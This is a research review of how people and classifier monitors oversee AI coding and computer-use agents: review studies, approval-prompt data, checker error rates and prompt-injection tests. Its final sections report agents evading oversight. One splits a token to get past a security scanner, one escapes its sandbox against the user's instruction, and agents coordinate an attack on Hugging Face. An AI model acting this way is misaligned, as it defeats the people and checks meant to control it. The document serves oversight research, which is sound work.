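The share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5. The defect participants fixed least often was a wrong comparison symbol, much like the one in the grading program. Each task had about 12 participants, so the ranking of the tasks is uncertain.

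The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- *Behavioral oversight* is what people can be seen doing to check, such as inspecting code, running examples or questioning the agent.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

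A person can score highly on the first two without achieving the third. In 65 of the 71 cases with usable results, participants did something beyond the required check. This is how far they got:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
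| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced a result that would have exposed the defect. In the charges task, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To run a useful test, participants had to think of a way the code might be wrong and choose an input for which right and wrong code would give different results.

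Reviewers had the code and the requirements throughout, so most of these mistakes came from not using the evidence. Telling reviewers which requirements the tests haven't covered might help more than telling them how many tests passed, although the study didn't test this.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They made extra checks about equally often in both halves, but they targeted and interpreted the later checks better. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

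Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative than ratings of confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer when they recognized a defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but they presumably spent some of that time repairing it.

The paper doesn't seem to report how often participants rejected or damaged correct code, so it's unclear whether better detection came with more false rejections. Each task was also a single function that took a few minutes, and a silent defect in a large change may be harder to find.

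### What developers read and skip

Developers describe similar habits in their own work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. When reviewing finished work, some went through the diff file by file, often starting with the most important features. Others looked at the names and inputs of functions, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked the agent to draw.

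They rarely watched agents work, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning. When they did look at the reasoning or the action log, they skimmed it. One reason may be that they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used in reviews:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
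- They skimmed the code, explanations and summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library.

The grading change could pass all four. The plan to split the file is sensible, the tests pass, nothing looks odd at a glance, and someone unfamiliar with the late-work policy has no reason to question the new rule.

Some developers reviewed differently. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, and another let agents "run wild" only on prototypes. Developers also complained that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Showing them what changed since their last review, along with the full diff, could reduce that work.

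These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews show which shortcuts exist, but not how common those shortcuts are or how many defects they let through.

### Change size, file order and explanations

Research on code review that predates today's coding agents suggests that a diff's layout can affect which defects people find. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so the researchers renamed the files to swap the positions of two that contained defects. One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2 because it used "greater than 2". The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program add an extra shipping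 charge.

The odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. For example, if 60% of reviewers would find it in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last. File position had no effect on whether reviewers found the missing command. The discount error closely resembles the altered grading rule, so reviewers could be more likely to miss the altered rule if "penalties.py" came near the end of a long diff.

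Fregnan and colleagues also studied 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files shown earlier in a review received more comments, even after allowing for factors such as the number of added lines. Comments are a weaker measure than defects found, since a file may get few comments because it has few problems.

Alphabetical order is easy to replace. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes earlier work on one large project, where listing the files with the largest changes first put the files that needed most attention nearer the top than alphabetical order did. But this order might not help with the grading change, because the altered rule could be in one of the files that changed least. Listing files with changed logic before files with only moved code would be more useful.

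The evidence on change size is less direct. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of file order and later bug fixes in 182 projects, cites earlier research that linked larger changes to less effective review. But larger changes may also be more complicated or more urgent, which could explain the link. An experiment could isolate the effect of size by putting the same altered rule in a 60-line change and a 600-line change, with only harmless edits added to the longer one.

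Larger changes may be harder to review partly because they often require reviewers to connect distant pieces of code. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers with better working memory were better at finding defects spread across several places, while working memory was only weakly related to finding other defects. For the grading program, the agent could first submit a change that only moves code, then submit any changes to the rules in a separate request. A tool could check that the moved lines are identical, so the reviewer would only need to read the lines that differ.

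Explanations attached to a change may direct reviewers' attention to some problems and away from others. In another experiment that Fregnan and colleagues describe, an existing comment that pointed out a bug reminded reviewers of a type of bug they didn't usually look for, and it did not make them overlook other types. That comment was accurate, but an agent's note that it made "no functional changes" could be wrong.

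Evidence on agents' explanations is mostly observational. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study that linked characteristics of agents' descriptions to how much reviewers engaged and whether they merged the change, but didn't establish that the descriptions caused the difference. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most trusted AI-written requests less at first but reported checking them in much the same ways as human-written ones. It calls for controlled experiments on summaries of a change's origin, statements of who is responsible for it, and tests that a person has validated. Such experiments should include false descriptions and incomplete tests.

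### What merge and revert rates cannot show

The amount of code awaiting review also affects how closely reviewers can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

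Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not have caused all of that increase. In a comparison that allowed for company-wide changes each month, AI use multiplied a developer's output by an estimated factor of about 1.46.

Review capacity did not keep up. The total number of requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, which doubled the load per reviewer. Review changed in several ways:

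| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many requests without comment as before. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that they missed more defects. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

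Human review is limited outside this company too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Human-written code often goes unreviewed too. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), 75.3% of human-written pull requests had no explicit review, compared with 58.2% of agent-written ones.

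At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes (the revert rate) barely changed. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

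A merge rate measures how often reviewers accept changes, whether or not the changes are correct. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to the change and undoes the change instead of fixing it. If nobody notices that the grading program treats some late work differently, the faulty change counts as a successful merge and never appears in the revert rate.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and reviewers never reject good work. With careful review, they catch 60 of the faulty changes and merge the other 40. Developers later find and revert 10 of those. With lighter review, reviewers catch only 30 faulty changes and merge 70. If developers also know the code less well, they might still revert only 10. The merge rate would rise from 94% to 97% and the revert rate would stay at about 1%, but the number of faulty changes left in the program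 would double from 30 to 60.

To measure missed defects, a company could take a random sample of merged changes and have experts review them again with more time, the surrounding code and a behavioral comparison. If they found serious faults in 10 of 200 changes, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. The company could also plant known defects in test copies of real changes to measure how often reviewers catch them with each view.

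## What agent products show the people who approve or review actions

Pull requests let people review an agent's work after it has finished. Agent products also ask users to approve single actions, such as deleting a file or sending data to a website, while the agent is working. The user has to judge the proposed action before there is a result to inspect. In some products, a judge model now makes most of these decisions instead.

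### What Claude Code and Codex show

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves most edits, shell commands and network connections, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Codex works in a sandbox that limits what it can change or connect to. Its approval prompts are mainly for actions outside the sandbox, such as editing a file in another folder or using the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

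The table compares Claude Code, as documented in November 2026, with Codex, as documented in May and June 2026, and includes a few details from other developers.

| Question | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What does an approval prompt contain? | The proposed action; for a shell command, also an option to switch to automatic approval | A request to do something the sandbox doesn't allow |
| Is the full command or diff visible? | Prompts stay visible, but long tool output shrinks to one line | The user opens a diff panel |
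| Is the reasoning visible? | Only in a detailed view | The agent's updates are visible, but its private reasoning is not |
| Is there a replay? | A saved text transcript, which the user can reopen | A saved thread, which the user can resume |
| How does the user review finished work? | In a code editor or as a diff | In the diff panel, or with a command that runs an automated review |
| What can be exported? | Session transcripts and usage logs | Local transcripts, and audit logs on some business plans |

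Claude Code saves much more than it shows on screen. Pressing Ctrl+O opens a transcript viewer, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, an analysis by the developers of a competing tool, describes what appears to be the same design. The default view shortens tool output, and the detailed view adds the full output and the model's thinking. Experimenters who copy this display should record who opens the detailed view, because many people may never see the evidence in it.

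Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found that Claude Code deleted its session logs after 30 days unless the user changed a setting. Companies can collect the agent's replies through a separate logging system, but Anthropic removes the text unless the company has turned on logging for replies or for users' prompts. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes an interface that companies on the Enterprise and Edu plans can use to get audit logs.

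Claude Code can also ask for approval of a whole plan before it edits anything. The user can change the plan in a text editor, send it back, or approve it and choose whether to review each edit. But approving a plan doesn't confirm that the agent followed it, and relying on that approval is one of the shortcuts Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers.

Claude Code has a feature called "You should know", which is off by default. A second model reads the conversation and points out something the user may have missed, such as a tradeoff the agent never mentioned. This model can't open files or run commands, so it can't find mistakes that don't show up in the conversation.

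### Browser and computer-use agents

When Codex controls desktop applications, the user approves its access to each one, even if a judge model handles other requests. The judge model can approve access to new websites, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A user who approves access to an application or website learns little about what the agent will do there. In the calendar example, a user could approve access to the calendar without learning that the agent would later choose "All events".

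When Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, works with Claude Code's automatic approval, the checker blocks browser actions that could send page content, cookies or login details to another site. Anthropic lets the agent open web addresses that the user named. These rules mainly prevent leaks, so they might not catch a wrong choice on a permitted page.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI shows more of the work itself, though users in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies still missed errors.

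In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Apple researchers Cheng, Liang and colleagues studied what people want from such products. They first reviewed existing systems and interviewed eight practitioners, then grouped the design choices into categories, including how users give instructions, how the agent explains itself, how much control users have, and how users think the agent works.

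The researchers then observed 20 participants using what appeared to be a web agent but was secretly controlled by a researcher, a setup called a Wizard-of-Oz study. This let the team test reactions to normal work, errors and risky actions without relying on a real agent to produce them. Needs varied by person and situation, which suggests that a single fixed display won't suit everyone. The researchers asked participants about their experience, so the study can't show which display would help users catch the most errors.

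### How automatic approval works

Anthropic calls its automatic approval system auto mode. By November 2026, it was the default for new Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. In outline, it handles each action as follows:

1. It applies the user's own rules for actions to allow, forbid or ask about.
2. It allows actions that only read data and most edits inside the project folder.
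3. It sends almost everything else to a judge model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Codex has a similar system called Auto-review. A separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox, while actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review. In the May 2026 version, users had to turn it on. By August, they could turn it on for a command-line session with the `--approve-for-me` option (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). OpenAI uses Auto-review itself, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

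The two checkers see different parts of the session:

| Material | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's earlier actions | Yes, except simple lookups | Relevant ones |
| What the tools returned | No | Relevant results |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No |
| Further facts | Project instructions, and some facts that Claude Code looks up | Can make read-only checks, but rarely does |

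The Claude Code column describes checks that the program itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the checking as part of the normal requests to the model.

### Why Anthropic hides the agent's text from its checker

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the classifier's view is limited partly because the agent could otherwise talk it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved an action. *Gaming the Judge* similarly found that false reasoning misled judges of web agents.

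The second reason is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. If the agent follows the instructions, the classifier receives the resulting action but not the text that caused it. An attempt to send passwords to an unknown website looks suspicious even without that text. A separate program scans the page and warns the agent if it finds a likely attack.

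Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of actions that went beyond users' requests. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore kept both the user's messages and the agent's actions in the input.

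A classifier that doesn't see tool results may have to block correct actions. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete job "abc123". The classifier can't check whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

The view also has to describe the action clearly enough. If the calendar agent's command named the whole series, the classifier could compare that with the request to cancel one meeting, but it couldn't if the command were only "click [44]".

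Even a clear command can be harmless or destructive depending on the state of the computer. For example, `git reset --hard` returns files to an earlier saved version, which can destroy a day's work if there are unsaved changes but otherwise deletes nothing of value. Claude Code therefore checks for unsaved changes and shows the classifier the result. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. A person reading an approval prompt would need the same facts to judge these commands.

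Some evidence suggests that adding such facts helps. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it hadn't, the classifier went from missing 12% to missing 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also changed the rules for handling data, which may explain part of the improvement.

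### How often the checkers are wrong

The published error rates come from very different tests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates for Codex.

| Checker | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed 17% |
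| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed 5.7% |
| Codex | Real requests that OpenAI users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond the request | Allowed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt-injection attacks | Allowed 0.7% |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, because it comes from actions a real agent attempted. But the sample had only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier in that test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than the current default.

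In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence as the user's consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier had both the request and the command, so it seems to have failed to use evidence it already had.

Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but that would interrupt more harmless work. The classifier first makes a quick decision about each action, then checks again only those it flagged. The quick decision alone missed 6.6% of the real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second step cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

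The Codex figure for refused requests is measured against the user's approval, so a correct refusal counts as an error if the user carelessly approved something dangerous. Auto-review caught 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but 90.2% across all categories, which include deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block.

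Both products also let some actions through without checking them. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of Claude Code on 128 ambiguous tasks involving software infrastructure. The system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. The test used deliberately unclear permissions and judged the whole approval system, so its result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

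A test of the complete product can also be a poor measure of its checker. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. With permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 of 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Without checks, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Auto-review stopped many attacks but missed others.

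### How carefully people read approval prompts

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and later gave a figure of 97%. By comparison, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts propose something dangerous. A careful user might refuse those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but unwanted, and so approve 97%. Someone who refuses 30 prompts at random has the same approval rate but only a 3% chance of catching any given dangerous prompt. Similarly, Codex's reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests in its usability test, which doesn't by itself show that it is careless.

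The higher rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret. People may read plans more closely, but they may also have more reasons to change them, since a safe plan can still take an approach the user dislikes.

Planted dangers provide better evidence about attention. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, without letting that command run. They also gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals imply these counts:

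| Classifier | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89.0%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6%. At this level of attention, a person checking the commands that the classifier allowed would add very little.

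Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after at least 50 prompts. Repeated prompts may have worn them down, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through them fastest, so the comparison doesn't isolate fatigue.

The experiment may underestimate how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers had no real files at risk. It may also overestimate how well the classifier works in normal use, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a real agent's mistake is often a plausible next step. The results omit how many harmless commands the testers refused, so they can't show how well people told safe commands from dangerous ones.

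Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command starting with "python". This rule can let an agent do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

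### The case for fewer prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that frequent prompts make users less safe, because people stop reading them or turn them off. An automatic reviewer can check every risky action without fatigue, and it lets the agent continue for hours while the user does something else. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, and 720 needed approval. OpenAI's Auto-review rejected seven of those. Codex found safer alternatives for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so the user received 3 prompts instead of 720.

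Showing reviewers fewer prompts could also give them much more reason to read each one. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a checker has the error rates that Anthropic measured on real actions. It would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only those 48, about one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 without the checker. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead unseen.

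The companies do not claim that automatic approval replaces careful review. Anthropic writes that automatic approval is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully, and recommends manual review for important changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving actions, and warn that an agent hiding its aims could make a harmful request look innocent or cause harm inside the sandbox.

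Both companies also benefit when people use their agents more. Anthropic reports that business users with auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than those without it, although the two groups may differ in other ways. If the same number of reviewers must handle the extra pull requests, automatic approval may shift some work from approving actions to reviewing finished code. He and colleagues observed that this review work can grow quickly.

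### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current products weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Agents can cause costly or irreversible harm, and neither testing them beforehand nor checking their final output will catch every problem. People therefore need to oversee them while they work.
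2. Current products make this difficult. A user has to pursue their own goal, follow a fast and lengthy record, and judge each request as an expert would.
3. Relying on automation gives people less practice at the task and makes them less aware of what is happening. They are then poorly prepared when the system needs help. The researcher Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983.
4. Developers often train AI models on human feedback. If overseers become worse at noticing errors, their feedback may teach later systems to make the same errors.

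Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should design products around what a person needs to understand, instead of just displaying what the agent produces. They propose well-chosen pauses and displays that help people catch up with the agent's work. They also recommend that employers train overseers to recognize fatigue, rotate them between duties, and give them ways to keep practicing their skills.

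Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people often approve dangerous actions, and the studies of Magentic-UI show that a long record can be hard to use. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker because it comes largely from other kinds of automation and AI use, and a drop in attention during one session doesn't show that a programmer has become worse at programming.

The companies and their critics agree that constant approval prompts work badly. They disagree more about what role the person should have once the prompts are gone. Auto mode brings the user back in after the classifier has blocked several actions, which may be hours after the user was last involved. The user then has to understand an unfamiliar situation and decide whether the classifier or the agent is right. Claude Code lists the blocked actions and lets the user approve them, but in most sessions the agent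 gets only the name of the rule that a blocked action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration".

An experiment could test whether people are ready to judge an action that a checker has blocked. One group would be asked to approve or reject every risky action in a long session, while another would see only the blocked ones. Both would then judge the same blocked actions, some dangerous and some harmless. A third group would also see only blocked actions, but would first read a short account of what the agent had done since they last looked. If the second group did worse than the first but the third did not, helping people catch up would be a better remedy than bringing back all the prompts.

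## Matching the experimental view to oversight in deployment

Someone who has to approve a pending action can't see its result yet. A developer reviewing a pull request can, and someone investigating an accident also knows that something went wrong. An experiment that puts overseers in one of these positions may not predict how well they would do in another. Most oversight of agents in use falls into four situations:

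| Situation | Information available | Time allowed | What can still be undone | Closest experimental view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving one pending action | The request, the proposed action and perhaps some earlier steps | Seconds, while the agent waits | The pending action, but not always earlier ones | An episode cut off just before the action |
| Accepting finished work | The result, the agent's report and whatever record the product keeps | Minutes | Drafts and unmerged code, but not sent messages or payments | The final output or final state, with the record available on request |
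| Automatic monitoring of whole sessions | Every recorded step so far | Seconds per check, for as long as the agent runs | Whatever the agent hasn't done when the monitor pauses it | A growing trajectory, in a set where most episodes are harmless |
| Investigating an incident | Saved records, often from many agents, and the knowledge that something went wrong | Days to months | Usually little of the harm, though developers can prevent a repeat | Complete trajectories of known failures, with search tools |

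Most experiments on views resemble accepting finished work, because the overseer judges a complete episode. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is closer to approving a pending action. Raj and colleagues studied searches for the cause of a known failure, which resemble an incident investigation.

Telling overseers that an episode failed, or showing them what happened next, gives them information that approvers and live monitors never have.

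### Explaining a failure and preventing one

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether models that can explain a failure can also prevent it. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, and in the failed episodes they were calculating compensation for late deliveries or handling orders affected by a product recall. The software can restore the exact state before any step and let the agent continue from there. A program then checks the refunds, cancellations, stock levels and emails, so the scores don't depend on a judge model.

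The researchers compared two kinds of oversight:

| | Diagnosis after the fact | Live intervention |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer sees | The task, the tools and the complete trajectory | The task, the tools, the trajectory so far and the pending action |
| What it knows about the outcome | The episode failed, but not why | Nothing |
| Where it can act | At any step | Only before a refund, cancellation, email, stock change or declaration that the task is complete |

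In both cases, the overseer replaces one action and the same agent continues alone. The overseer can't send the agent any advice. The score is

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after replaying the original action

with each rate taken over five continuations. The second rate removes the successes that the agent would have achieved anyway on another try.

In one episode, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven models replaced the email, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five after the original, a causal repair of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the last refund instead. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the original refund, so it scored −60.

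The researchers used 62 failed episodes that rarely succeeded when they replayed the original action. For the live test, they added 25 successful episodes to measure needless interventions. Four models took both tests, with these results for causal repair on the failed episodes:

| Model | After the fact | Live | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
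| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) | 2 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) | 8 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) | 1 of 25 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse in the live test, where it was the weakest of the five supervisors despite being among the better models at diagnosis. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that took only the live test, scored 43.5. The models also couldn't be ranked reliably by their diagnosis scores. Thirteen models scored between 32.3 and 51.3, and no two of them differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

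Balanced accuracy alone would have hidden Sol's weakness. Sol intervened in all 62 failing episodes and in only 3 of the 25 successful ones. If we count an intervention as a rejection, its balanced accuracy was 94%, the same as Gemini's. But Gemini's interventions repaired about 15 points more. An experiment on live approval should therefore measure both whether the overseer objects and what happens afterward.

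Sol seems to have intervened too early. In 81% of its interventions on failing episodes, it made the agent read a document or record instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41–48% for the other supervisors. The agent could do this reading and still make the mistake later. The limited choice of steps is a less likely explanation, since in 90% of its valid diagnoses Sol named a step at which a live supervisor could also have acted.

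The study doesn't show which missing information caused the drop, because the live supervisor lacked both the later steps and the knowledge that the episode had failed. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding two groups. One would see the complete episode without learning the outcome, and the other would see only the steps so far but know that the episode was going to fail.

The results come from one simulated shop, and a single small agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. The successful episodes came mostly from a stronger agent, so supervisors might have intervened because they recognized the weaker agents' style. An additional check suggests that style wasn't the reason, because supervisors intervened needlessly in only 8% of the weaker agents' successes, compared with 18% of the stronger agent's.

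The best step to correct may also differ from the step where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can lead to success. A live supervisor only needs to correct the refund, but an investigator who wants to prevent similar failures needs to find the skipped policy.

### When each action looks acceptable

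Overseers who judge actions one at a time can miss harm that is apparent only from the sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model was supposed to solve a problem, but it noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and joined them only when its program ran, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner.

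A reviewer shown the new program by itself might see only code that joins pieces of text. The earlier blocked attempt shows what the code is for. Approval prompts could therefore list recent blocked actions next to the pending one, which would take far less time to read than the whole trajectory. The model also wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner. An overseer that doesn't receive the agent's text, such as Claude Code's classifier, would have to infer this from the actions.

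In another case, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then opened the pull request. Someone who saw only the last few steps could compare them with the benchmark's rules and find nothing wrong. A monitor therefore has to be shown the user's restrictions, however long the session becomes.

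OpenAI responded to such cases by adding a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, and it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. But it gives no counts or false alarm rate, and the model may not have misbehaved the same way in the replays, so the test is weak evidence of how much the wider view helped.

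A controlled test could use two versions of each harmful episode, one in which the agent uses a single forbidden command and one in which it achieves the same result through several ordinary-looking steps. Overseers would see the pending action alone, the action with recent blocked attempts, or the whole trajectory. The test would also need harmless sessions containing the same ordinary-looking steps, since an overseer could otherwise succeed by treating those steps as suspicious.

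Error rates for single actions also don't carry over to sessions. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in one test. If those errors were independent, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block.

### What outside investigators could see

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators could learn about it in six days at OpenAI. Two were METR staff, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had:

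- more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board
- about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- access to GPT-5.6 Sol to help them read, of which they used about $400,000 worth

They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

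Even this unusually rich view depended on how OpenAI selected the records. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then substantially revised their account. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was part of the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

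Three people couldn't read all this in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often directed further agents, search the records and select excerpts for people to inspect. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. METR says the investigators often had to defer to it, so much of what they saw was model-written summaries.

Some of those summaries were wrong or misleading. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, but the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators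 couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

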